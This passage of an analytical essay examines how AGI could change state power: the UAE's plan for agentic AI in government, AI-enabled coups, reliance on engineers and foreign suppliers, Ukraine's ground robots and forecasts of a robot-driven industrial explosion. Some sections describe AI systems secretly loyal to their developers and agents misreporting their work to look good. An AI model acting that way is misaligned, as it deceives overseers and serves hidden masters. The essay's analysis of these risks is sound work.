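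The plan applies to ministries and other federal bodies. The seven emirates have their own governments, which run many everyday services, including Dubai's electricity and water. In May the Cabinet approved the first list of federal services to convert, covering services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Each federal body must form a team under its minister or head, which sets its own targets and measures of progress (Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court are aiming for 75 per cent (Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026)).

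Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, explained why the government chose 50 per cent in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. Officials had mapped all government services and judged that about 70 per cent could tolerate some use of AI, while the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30 per cent. To convert half of all services, the government must convert about five in every seven that it considers safe enough.

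Al Olama also said that any decision affecting a person's livelihood is "a red line" for agents, while they can have more autonomy in simple document renewals. The boundary will be hard to draw, since a shopkeeper who can't renew a trade licence may lose their livelihood. Every federal AI agent must connect to what Al Olama calls a control tower, which logs the agent's actions and reasoning so that people and other AI systems can audit them.

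The announcements include no target for cutting staff. One aim is to lower operating costs, but the government is also training 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, to use agents.

### How to count half

Half of a government's services may be much more or much less than half of its work. Suppose a ministry has five simple renewal services that take staff five minutes per request and five complicated services that take ten hours per request. If 900 of every 1,000 requests are for renewals, staff spend 75 hours on renewals and 1,000 hours on the complicated cases.

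| What the ministry automates | Share of services | Share of requests | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five simple services | 50% | 90% | 7% |
| The five complicated services | 50% | 10% | 93% |

Al Olama's account of the risks suggests that the government will start with simple services. A ministry that automated only those could say it had met the target, but its staff would have time for just 7.5 per cent more work.

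Dubai's electricity and water authority announced that it had made 16 of its 21 services (76 per cent) autonomous in under 90 days. Thirteen of those 16 are supported by the same payment reconciliation framework, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a progress report from the state news agency. The count of services may be correct, but it is a poor measure of how much work people no longer do.

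Federal bodies will also help decide what counts as agentic. Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* describes a self-assessment based on technical and operational criteria. Since ministers' reviews depend on adoption, their staff have a reason to overcount. Staff hours per completed case would be harder to manipulate, especially if an outside auditor measured them.

The official wording has become looser since April. The strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November calls for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures (WAM, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026). A department where officials make every decision with an AI assistant's help might meet that description, but it would not fulfil April's promise of autonomous decisions. Translation from Arabic may explain part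 of the difference, but an August workshop for federal officials adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables" (WAM, *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government*, 2026).

### Progress by November 2026

The federal government launched its first four agents on 20 May, less than a month after announcing the plan. According to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026), one supports procurement teams, one helps verify data in tax audits, one finds information for customer service staff and one assists IT technicians. All four seem to help officials rather than replace them.

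In June more than 300 officials from 50 UAE federal bodies attended a workshop in Dubai. Each body had to launch at least one AI-enabled service or operation within 90 days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government*. In October the government opened a laboratory where ministries can develop and test agents with the public before launching them.

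The most autonomous examples in WAM's October report come from individual emirates. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences and medical appointments without waiting for a request. In July Ajman, one of the smaller emirates, completed what it called the country's first trade licence renewal by an agent. The system warns the business before the licence expires and directs its owner to an AI assistant. If the tenancy contract also needs renewing, the assistant arranges that with the municipality first, then renews the licence.

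These examples show that agents can complete routine transactions from start to finish. But the report gives no running total for the federal target, and about seven of the 24 months have passed. In November the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. Mira, an assistant that will let people ask for any connected federal service in their own words, will open to the public in March 2027. Until then there is little evidence of how much federal work agents can take over.

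### Attention and distorted orders

AGI could do much more than software for renewing licences. Bullock and colleagues consider a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They argue that it could solve two problems that the American political scientist Herbert Simon saw in every large organisation.

People can focus on only a few things at once, so agencies divide up the work, rely on standard procedures and pass short summaries to their leaders, who never learn most of what their staff know. Copies of an AGI could read every file and work on thousands of cases in parallel.

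Orders also change as they pass down an organisation. If an organisation has 80,000 employees and each manager supervises eight people, it needs six levels below the person at the top. If 90 per cent of what a leader wants survives each step down, 53 per cent (0.9^6) survives all six. At 99 per cent per step, 94 per cent survives. AI agents that take instructions directly from the leader need only one step.

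Bullock and colleagues consider both a single vast system that handles every task and separate agents that apply stated criteria in the same way to every case. They don't think either would be purely good. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that people stay free only while the state and society keep each other in balance. AGI could make the state strong enough to dominate everyone, or give companies and other groups so much power that the state can no longer govern them.

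The calculation treats every change to an order as a loss, but some of the 47 per cent loss comes from officials quietly correcting orders that would not have worked in their districts.

### Rule without willing people

Rulers who fear a coup often prefer loyal subordinates to capable ones, because the general who wins wars is also best placed to overthrow them. The political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote that totalitarian rulers fill posts with "crackpots and fools" because their lack of talent makes them dependable. Such regimes govern badly as a result. AI agents could in principle give a ruler both ability and obedience.

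Some officials have said openly that replacing people with AI attracts them. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that they need no salary and won't get arrested. They also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she ran onto a live Russian news programme with an anti-war sign.

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI can do the work, produce the revenue and fight, a state no longer needs its citizens for these things and loses much of its practical reason to listen to them. Citizens can lose bargaining power without anyone planning it, as each ministry or company replaces people to cut costs.

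The UAE already depends less on its taxpayers than most states do, because it has no personal income tax and oil has long paid for much of its government. Yet since 1999 one federal programme has approved more than 75,000 housing support grants, worth over 54 billion dirhams (about $15 billion), according to WAM. A state can treat citizens generously without needing their taxes. But the UAE still needs its citizens' loyalty and employs many of them, so this is only weak evidence about how a state would behave if it needed neither their loyalty nor their work.

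A coup has always needed many participants, and soldiers or officials can stop it by refusing to take part. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle for people who plan to seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. AI developers could make systems secretly loyal to themselves before the army or government adopts them. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

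The fewer people a plot needs, the more likely it is to stay secret. If a plot needs 500 people and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power of 500, or 0.7 per cent. If AI agents replace all but 20 of them, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Real people don't decide independently, since one colonel's refusal encourages others. This makes large plots harder to predict, but it is less of a threat to a ruler who needs few human participants.

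Smaller acts of disobedience may disappear too. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, points out that officials who delay, leak or refuse to cooperate have long helped protect democracy, and warns that autocrats will use AI surveillance to find and remove them. If a minister asks a tax office to audit a critic, an official might lose the file or call a journalist, but an AI agent that obeys the minister will do neither.

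### Lost detail and conflicting goals

Farrell and Shalizi reply in *AI as Social Technology* that this misunderstands both AI and bureaucracy. They think the misunderstanding has already influenced policy. Soon after Donald Trump won a second term, one of them heard from someone close to Trump's cost-cutting team that firing large numbers of experts would not harm national security, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to cut most of their jobs anyway.

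They accept that language models can help a bureaucracy a great deal. The US armed services use such different terms that the Pentagon has a programme to agree on definitions, and a model can translate between the services. It can also connect papers in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida. But any summary of a complicated society leaves things out, whether it is a census category, a price or a model's output. AI leaves out different things from a human office, and often nobody can tell what they are.

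Replacing officials with AI agents does the most harm to people with unusual cases. Developers train a model to do well on average, which can mean worse results on rare cases in exchange for better results on common ones. When a family fits none of the welfare categories, a model may put it in the nearest one with great confidence, whereas an official may rethink what the rule is for.

Their second objection is that an agency's goals can conflict. The Work Projects Administration, a US agency that created jobs during the Depression, had to help unemployed people immediately and also spend money in ways that would revive the economy. There is no common unit for comparing these aims. Officials at every level of an agency face smaller versions of this choice, and they settle many of them by adjusting to one another without waiting for an order. More computing power can't determine how much weight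 each aim should get.

Subordinates will also learn to influence whatever their superiors read. When Chinese leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, officials found ways to improve the figures. If leaders rely on AI summaries instead, officials can have their staff write documents that lead the model to flattering summaries. The UAE's self-assessments could tempt officials in the same way.

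The objection about unusual cases is the weakest against AGI, because an AI that failed whenever a case was unusual would not match a well-educated adult and so would not be AGI. Farrell and Shalizi doubt that anything descended from current models will overcome this problem, but that bears on whether AGI will arrive, not on what it could do for a state. Some detail would still be lost, since no leader could read all the information the agents held. But an agent could keep the whole file and go back to it when someone appealed.

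The objection about goals still fully applies, because AGI cannot discover the one correct balance between conflicting aims. But it limits rulers less than it seems to, since a dictator can impose a balance without knowing the correct one. The objection is a bigger problem for elected governments, because much of their bargaining between interests happens inside agencies. If AI agents replace the officials who do this bargaining, people must do it elsewhere or accept the AI's guess at the right balance.

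Replacing officials with AI agents would leave fewer people who could distort reports. Companies and citizens would still have reasons to mislead the state, and they could use AGI to do it. The agents might also misreport their own work if their developers had rewarded them for reports that looked good.

### Zero Trust

China has tried using software to watch officials rather than replace them. A system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged about 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The officials it monitored pressured local governments, which began to roll it back in 2019.

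In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier discuss how AI might free autocrats from unreliable subordinates. Gunitsky thinks Zero Trust probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. Its software could easily combine records, but the state still needed the officials it had exposed to collect taxes and run towns. Those officials could resist a system that threatened them, and the government would have had to find thousands of replacements if it dismissed them all at once.

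One abandoned system is limited evidence. The national leadership might have kept the system if it had cared more, and the officials who were flagged were not necessarily corrupt. The case is also better evidence about monitoring officials than about replacing them, since officials have much less power to object once an agent has taken their jobs.

One difficulty in automating officials' jobs is that the government needs their help to do it. Officials know how their offices really work, including the exceptions that no manual mentions, and they control much of the data that agents need. This is another reason the UAE's decision to train and praise its staff, without setting a target for dismissals, makes sense. If the plan later leads to large job cuts, officials in other countries will have less reason to cooperate with similar plans.

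### Engineers and foreign suppliers

Gunitsky and Schneier's main reply is that replacing officials makes a ruler depend on the engineers who run the AI instead. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes removed them. An engineer can change which threats a system reports or delay its alerts during a crisis, and the ruler may never notice. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched his troops towards Moscow in June 2023, President Putin relied on his security services to track their progress. In a similar crisis, a future ruler might rely on software that a few disaffected engineers have slowed down.

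Replacing officials with AI agents changes the risk of sabotage as well as moving it to the engineers who run the system. Suppose 500 officials each do an equal share of the government's work, and each has a 1 per cent chance of sabotaging that share. The ruler can expect to lose about 1 per cent of the work. If 20 engineers can each stop the whole system, and each has the same 1 per cent chance of doing so, the ruler has an 18 per cent chance of losing all of it.

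Rules about who can change the system can reduce that danger. Al Olama compares the UAE's controls on agents to "maker and checker" systems in banks, where one person prepares a transaction and another approves it. If any change to the system needs two engineers, sabotage requires two disloyal ones, and the chance of having at least two among the 20 is 1.7 per cent. This assumes that the engineers don't recruit each other and that the checker understands the change. The second assumption may not be true if only a few people in the country can do the work.

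Russia's government has behaved as though it cannot easily replace such people. When IT specialists began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government deferred conscription for tech workers, exempted their companies from taxes, subsidised their mortgages and excused IT workers from the mobilisation that September. Even if only a few engineers are essential, a government can't know in advance which ones, so it has to keep far more of them content.

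Most governments cannot build the most advanced AI and have to rent it. Gunitsky notes that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the UAE's flagship AI project, a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. The UAE government's nine partners for training staff include Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services as well as Emirati companies, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026).

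A supplier's government can cut off access to AI models with little warning. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. If a country's tax office and ministries had relied on those models without a substitute, much of its government would have stopped working.

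The UAE has taken some precautions. FedAI will give federal bodies access to several commercial models and to open-source models that run on state-controlled infrastructure. The November strategy also calls for at least 90 per cent of agentic models and systems to run inside secure government infrastructure. An American company can't withdraw an open-source model that the UAE has already downloaded. But the UAE would still need foreign chips to expand or replace its computers, and an older model might do the work less well.

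Depending on foreign AI may even appeal to a ruler who mainly fears a coup. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard, foreign soldiers with no family or faction at court. Gunitsky compares rented AI to such guards and notes that Abu Dhabi's crown prince hired a foreign battalion in 2011 to deal with internal revolts. The comparison fits only partly, because American AI companies answer to the United States, while the Varangians had no other protector in Constantinople.

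Governments can also depend uncomfortably on suppliers at home, as the Pentagon found in its dispute with Anthropic.

### The last mile

The state still has to act on its surveillance and paperwork. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing". Autocrats still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. This problem is separate from the calibration dilemma that Anastasopoulos and Lian described earlier, because it would remain even if the state identified every opponent correctly.

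Xinjiang and ICE show how many people enforcement takes. Lian is concerned with whether those people will obey, which a head count does not measure. A force can look strong for years before its members refuse an order.

The UAE plan hardly tests whether AI agents would remove the check that disobedient officials place on rulers, because the first work agents are taking over is mostly work that officials were unlikely to refuse. The first agents deal with purchasing, tax records, customer service and IT, and Al Olama's red line keeps agents away from decisions that threaten livelihoods. An official seldom has a moral reason to refuse to renew a trade licence, for example.

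Lian's reply also leaves out enforcement through bank accounts, permits and benefits, which doesn't require police. Staff at banks and agencies could once refuse to take part, but automation removes them from the process. A state would still need people willing to detain a crowd that was no longer afraid.

### If AI maintained itself and robots enforced

Gunitsky says AI systems will need engineers for the foreseeable future, though he has met a prominent AI researcher who expects them to be fully autonomous soon. An AGI as good as skilled engineers could in principle repair, secure and retrain itself, and the argument about digital praetorians would then be much weaker. If robots could also make arrests and guard prisoners, a ruler would no longer need to persuade police officers or soldiers, and Lian's argument would fail too.

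The state would depend on foreign suppliers for longer. An AGI could design chips, but the state would still need factories, materials and electricity to make and run them. Data centres and robot factories would also give an enemy a small number of valuable targets, whereas a government of 80,000 people can keep working from other offices if some are attacked.

The ruler would also depend on the AI itself. Rulers who can't judge their engineers' work will find it even harder to judge an AGI that writes its own updates. Human soldiers have different opinions, so some may refuse an order that others accept, but thousands of copies of one model are likely to make the same choice. If the model has a flaw or a hidden loyalty to its developer, the ruler may find out only when every copy acts on it.

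This uniformity could also protect citizens. A ruler can get around one official's refusal by finding a more willing official, but that would not work if every AI agent refused illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers and governments to agree on rules against misuse, check models for secret loyalties and buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. They also want more than one group to have access to the most capable systems.

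Such safeguards have to be in place before people become unnecessary, because a ruler who still needs engineers, officials and soldiers has to bargain with them over what the AI will refuse to do. Everyone else loses most of their bargaining power once the agents and robots can maintain themselves and obey one person.

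## Robots that carry, build and fight

Better information could not give ICE more detention cells or the US Navy more Tomahawk missiles. But if AI could design and run machines that do physical work, including making more machines, a state could manufacture the labour it lacks. Ukraine is short of soldiers and already uses machines for some of the most dangerous work soldiers do, though people still drive nearly all of these machines by remote control.

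### Ukraine's supply robots

Aerial drones attack almost anything that moves near the front in Ukraine, in a zone more than 20 kilometres deep where the fighting is heaviest. Trucks seldom survive there, so soldiers often had to carry supplies the last stretch on foot. Since 2024 the army has increasingly sent unmanned ground vehicles instead, which are small robots on tracks or wheels that an operator steers by video.

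Ukraine's army logged 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 19,969 in July, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). The total reached 31,398 in October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). At that pace, the number of missions doubles about every four and a half months.

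Part of the rise may reflect better records, since units earn points towards new equipment for each mission they log. Much of the rise came from more units using robots. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports 117 such units in January and 230 in May. Missions per unit hardly changed, from 64 to 61.

A robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). If every October mission had carried a full load, the robots would have moved 200 to 300 tonnes a day along a front of roughly 1,200 kilometres. One well-equipped unit, the 3rd Assault Brigade, raised its robot deliveries from 30 tonnes a month in January 2025 to 300 tonnes a month in January 2026.

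The share of supplies that robots carry varies widely. The Insider's *Robots in arms* reports that they carried about 90 per cent in parts of the Pokrovsk sector. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, their share fell from as much as 80 per cent in summer to about 50 per cent when the weather worsened and machines ran short, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's war logistics go robotic in battle zones*. By May 2026 robots were doing all of the brigade's supply runs, according to Viktor Pavlov, an officer who founded a school for robot operators.

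In LB.ua's *UGVs under the spotlight* (2026), Pavlov also estimates that ground robots meet only 10 per cent of the need for supply and evacuation, and less than 1 per cent of the need for engineering and attack. For medical evacuations, the share is at most 0.3 per cent, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). The high figures come from a few units. Andriy Kushnerov, an officer in another battalion, told LB.ua that only about 10 of some 100 brigades make the best use of robots.

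Near Pokrovsk, a supply robot survived two trips on average. Kushnerov says that a brigade loses at least one a day if it keeps its supplies moving more or less normally. For 100 brigades, that would be at least 36,500 robots a year. Ukrainian factories delivered 15,000 in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. By August 2026 the defence ministry had signed contracts for over 22,000 more, which might come close to replacing such losses but would leave few robots to expand the fleet.

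Deliveries also lagged behind the contracts. Kushnerov knew of brigades that had received only two to five robots in four or five months. A tax exemption lapsed on 1 January 2026, and manufacturers warned that with the resulting 20 per cent tax, a fixed budget would buy about 17 per cent fewer robots.

Robots still cost much less than a soldier's death, even counting only the money the state pays out. Ukraine pays 15 million hryvnias (about $340,000) when a soldier is killed, enough to buy and deploy around 35 robots. In one rescue, Russian forces destroyed six robots before a seventh travelled 64 kilometres to bring back a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days. At the same price per robot, all seven would have cost about $68,000.

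Bidochko cites 2024 modelling by Ukraine's General Staff, who estimated that systematic use of ground robots could cut a unit's personnel losses by up to 30 per cent. The Modern War Institute reports the same figure as a reduction already achieved, but it is probably safer to treat it as a forecast.

### Operators, mechanics and loaders

Robots that keep soldiers out of danger don't necessarily reduce the number of soldiers needed, because each additional robot generally needs another operator. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes a robot that made 18 supply trips in a month and drove for 88.5 hours. This model carries about 200 kilograms, so each tonne took around 25 hours of driving.

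Armed robots need more people. A commander quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *The Ukrainian military is set to receive 15,000 combat robots this year* (2025) said each one needs at least four, including the crew of an aerial drone that relays the signal and watches the area. In late 2025 a robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days, but soldiers had to service and reload it every 48 hours. Kirichenko writes in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) that infantry still have to clear and hold ground when Russian troops slip into a town.

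Workshops of 10 to 12 people support the operators by repairing the robots and adapting them to local conditions. Pavlov says the army is short of radio technicians, electrical engineers, mechanics and welders. People also load and unload the cargo. When a brigade lacks soldiers, its robot company is the last to get any, and Kushnerov considers it a victory if such a company has 10 per cent of its planned staff.

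AI could reduce this need for people. In October 2026 a regiment of Ukraine's National Guard let AI drive a robot for 93 per cent of a 20-kilometre supply run, according to Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*. Another robot had already scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model. An operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. The regiment eventually wants one person to manage several robots. If each robot needed help 7 per cent of the time, one operator could in theory handle 14, provided no two needed help at once.

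Such robots would also depend less on the satellite links that Russia tries to jam. But even with perfect self-driving, the army would still need mechanics and loaders unless it had robots that can work with their hands.

### An industry that copies itself

The proposal for a self-expanding robot industry assumes robots that can do any manual job. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that machines have always needed people to run them, so there has been little use in building far more machines than workers could run. AI and dexterous robots would remove this limit.

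They expect a gradual start, with AI designing the robots and directing the people who build the first ones. Robots would then take over mining, making parts, assembling more robots, and building factories, power stations and chip plants. The industry could then double repeatedly without more human workers. Davidson and Hadshar make a similar case in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their doubling times on two rough calculations. In the first, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years. If three-quarters of factories do so, the total grows by 75 per cent every two years and doubles in about two and a half years. In the second, a robot costs $100,000, plus $25,000 a year to run. It works almost around the clock and does the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year, so it pays for itself in under six months.

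The payback calculation uses today's wages, which would fall as robots became common. It explains why investors would rush to build robots, but is weaker evidence of how long the rapid growth would last. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that industry might one day double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their total mass in under a week. But flies eat food that other organisms have made, while a factory has to start from ore.

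*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a firmer estimate. The US government publishes tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it uses. Binder replaced the workers in these tables with robots and computers, then calculated how fast the economy could grow if it used its output to copy itself. He assumed no new technology beyond AI and robots able to do the work.

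With factories running at wartime intensity, Binder's central growth rate is 0.788 a year. An economy growing steadily at a rate g doubles in

ln 2 / g

years, which here gives between ten and eleven months. The method is set out in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people consumed half of the output, it would be about 20 months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder lets production methods change to suit robots and gets four to eight months.

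Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would make little sense because nobody could staff them.

Binder's one-year figure applies to an economy made up mostly of heavy industry and robots. Today's economy would take several years to double its overall production, because it has few robots and too few machine tools to make them. In Binder's simulation of this transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two. Prices of physical goods rise at first, because robot builders compete with everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

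### How fast production grows now

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that about 16,000 humanoid robots were built in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but it started from almost nothing, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, doubles only about every eight years.

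Denain and Rivière also examined what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. Three years later, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precise gears that turn a motor's speed into force. Even if all the reducers now produced went into humanoids, there would be enough for at most about 500,000 robots a year.

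Binder expects tens of millions of robots to be built each year within a few years of AGI. Denain and Rivière's estimate differs in large part because they leave out robots that build robots and assume that people run the expansion.

The table compares some of these speeds. A quantity that doubles every year grows tenfold in 3.3 years.

| What grows | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
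| Ukraine's ground robot missions, January–October 2026 | 4.4 months | 14 months |
| Humanoid robots built per year, 2022–2025 | 6 months | 20 months |
| US fighter planes built per year, Second World War | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| Fully automated economy (Binder) | about 1 year | 3.3 years |
| Automated factories (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 2.5 years | 8 years |
| Patriot interceptors built per year, planned rise from 600 to 2,000 over seven years | 4 years | 13 years |
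| Robotic arms built per year, 2022–2025 | 8 years | 27 years |

The planned increase in Patriot output is slow even by the standards of human labour. At its fastest, wartime America multiplied its fighter production by 2.8 a year, because the government could convert car factories to military work. A state can increase output of one product very quickly by taking workers and materials from others. Binder's estimate is more radical because it applies to nearly all physical production at once, which leaves no other industry to take from.

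### Mines, power stations and building sites

An economy that doubles every year would soon need vast amounts of metal, but Binder argues that even much more expensive metal would barely slow its growth, because mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output. If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took two to three times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall by about 0.02 and the doubling time would lengthen by roughly a week.

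The copper supply only partly supports this reply. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that producing a hundred times today's energy from solar panels would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times all known and estimated deposits. The Earth's crust contains thousands of times more, but at an average concentration of 0.006 per cent, so extracting a tonne from average rock would mean processing at least 17,000 tonnes of it. Engineers would presumably switch to aluminium for many uses long before then. A tenfold increase in energy would need only about 2 billion tonnes, so copper deposits are unlikely to prevent the first few doublings.

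Oil would run short sooner. Binder estimates that building an economy four times as large would largely exhaust it, and burning coal instead would badly damage the climate. Running everything on electricity from solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Building the power plants fast enough is a harder problem than finding enough sunlight, since people use the equivalent of only about 0.01 per cent of what reaches the Earth.

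Construction time matters more as growth speeds up. If the rest of the economy doubles every ten months, equipment that sits in an unfinished factory for two years could have more than doubled elsewhere. Binder thinks robots working day and night could finish a factory in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so that speed is possible for some buildings, but most factories take one to two years.

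Permits and local opposition can slow construction further, as ICE found with its warehouses. Binder replies that at least one country would waive its rules and soon outproduce the others, and MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same argument. This is a good reason to doubt that regulation would stop such growth everywhere, but voters who object to the factories could still hold back a democratic government. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian states would have an advantage, because they can ignore environmental rules and make people consume less.

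### Tasks that stay slow

Automating most of an economy may achieve surprisingly little if the remaining tasks are essential. Suppose output depends equally on two tasks, done in amounts a and b, and that extra work on one only partly makes up for a lack of the other. A common way to write this is

Y = 2ab / (a + b).

If a and b both start at 1, output is 1. Robots could then increase a without limit, but output would never exceed 2.

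Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such slow tasks "weak links". They fitted a model to the history of American automation and used it to project future growth. In their projection, growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. They call the numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past.

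Binder replies that workers can move to the tasks that remain. If people must still do one task in 20, those who used to do the other 19 can help with it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short again. An agency that automates 95 per cent of its costs has the same ceiling, 1/(1 − 0.95). Binder's argument assumes that displaced workers, such as accountants, can do whatever jobs are left.

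The two forecasts differ mainly because Jones and Tonetti project the spread of automation from past trends, whereas Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job in industry. If Binder's assumption is right, history is a poor guide to the speed of growth. But if a few essential jobs can't be automated for decades, growth after the first 20-fold increase would again depend on people.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning is often easier for machines than movements a small child can make. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which computers can do all mental work after about 11.5 years but physical work only after 92. The gap comes from assuming that physical work needs ten million times as much computing, and that computing grows by about 22 per cent a year. If computing doubled every year, the 92 years would shrink to 27. The example shows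 how the order of automation might matter, but it is little help in predicting dates.

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through machines. This is good evidence that robot bodies can do skilled work when something intelligent controls them. Current AI can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers, but Denain and Rivière judged in April 2026 that most humanoids still couldn't do much useful work.

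Remote-controlled robots can also struggle when a capable person is in charge. Jorge Rivero, who wrote the Modern War Institute's article, disposed of bombs in Afghanistan as a US Marine. He once spent nearly 40 minutes moving a robot down a shallow ravine because none of its four cameras showed clearly what its tracks were about to hit. An AGI might interpret the pictures better, but it might also need more cameras, touch sensors and a reliable radio link. These cost much less than a soldier, but someone has to design, build and test them.

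### Experiments that take time

Binder's calculation requires no inventions beyond capable robots, but engineers still have to develop those robots. They can simulate a design thousands of times a day, but Ukrainian robots that work well on test ranges often encounter their hardest terrain for the first time in combat.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that laboratory work would hold back an AI that thinks quickly. They model research as about 70 per cent mental effort and 30 per cent physical work and equipment. Making technology advance ten times as fast would initially take 22 times as much mental effort if laboratories did not matter, and 80 times as much if physical work and equipment stayed fixed. They expect AI to supply far more than that. It could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and choose the remaining ones more carefully.

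This argument assumes that more thinking always helps. The economist Phil Trammell, interviewed by the research group Epoch AI, doubts it. However many engineers are sent to speed up an assembly line, he argues, there is a limit to what they can improve in five minutes. At Trammell's suggestion, MacAskill and Moorhouse tested a model with a similar limit. In it, even ten million times as many researchers gave only slightly more than a tenfold speed-up, and they concede that their case "no longer seems clear" on that assumption.

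Trammell adds that the error could also be in the opposite direction. Large human teams work slowly partly because each person understands only a little of the project, and a single AI with a much larger mind might not have that problem. None of these arguments uses measurements of how much time AI has saved in physical research. The delay is easy to see in drug research, where a trial that follows patients for two years takes two years however quickly an AI can read the results.

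### Chips, electricity and buildings

An AGI would need a lot of equipment. Binder uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A server with eight AI chips can do 30 times that. It also runs all year, while a person works about 2,000 hours a year, so one server could replace about 130 workers. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and networking, and uses about 12 kilowatts of electricity.

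On these figures, replacing the mental work of 100 million people would take about 770,000 servers, $330 billion and 9 gigawatts. But plausible estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. If the true requirement were 100 times Binder's central figure, the same work would take $33 trillion and more than 900 gigawatts, roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States. Efficiency improvements would reduce these requirements over time, but a state might have to wait years before it could afford to run an AGI in every office and robot.

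Chip factories may also be slow to expand. A commenter on Binder's post argued that the most advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because the industry that makes them is very complex and takes a long time to add capacity. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that starting more factories at once can make up for long delays, but he said the question needed closer study. Another commenter cited computer memory as a good indicator of what such a shortage looks like.

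Data centres are also hard to hide. If each site used one gigawatt, the central estimate of 9 gigawatts would require nine sites. An enemy that destroyed them could stop AI work equivalent to the mental work of 100 million people and disable any robots that depended on the servers. A government could spread the servers across hundreds of smaller buildings or put more computing inside the robots, at a higher cost. Otherwise it would have to defend the nine sites with interceptors, which are also scarce.

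### What a head start is worth

If such an industry started doubling in size, it would raise material limits, which better targeting cannot do. Binder points out that a country with few people but plenty of raw materials could build and use more weapons than a far more populous rival. The same factories could make police vehicles, prisons and robots to guard them. They could also make houses and hospitals, and Binder thinks that within about a decade of full automation everyone could live as well as a wealthy American does now.

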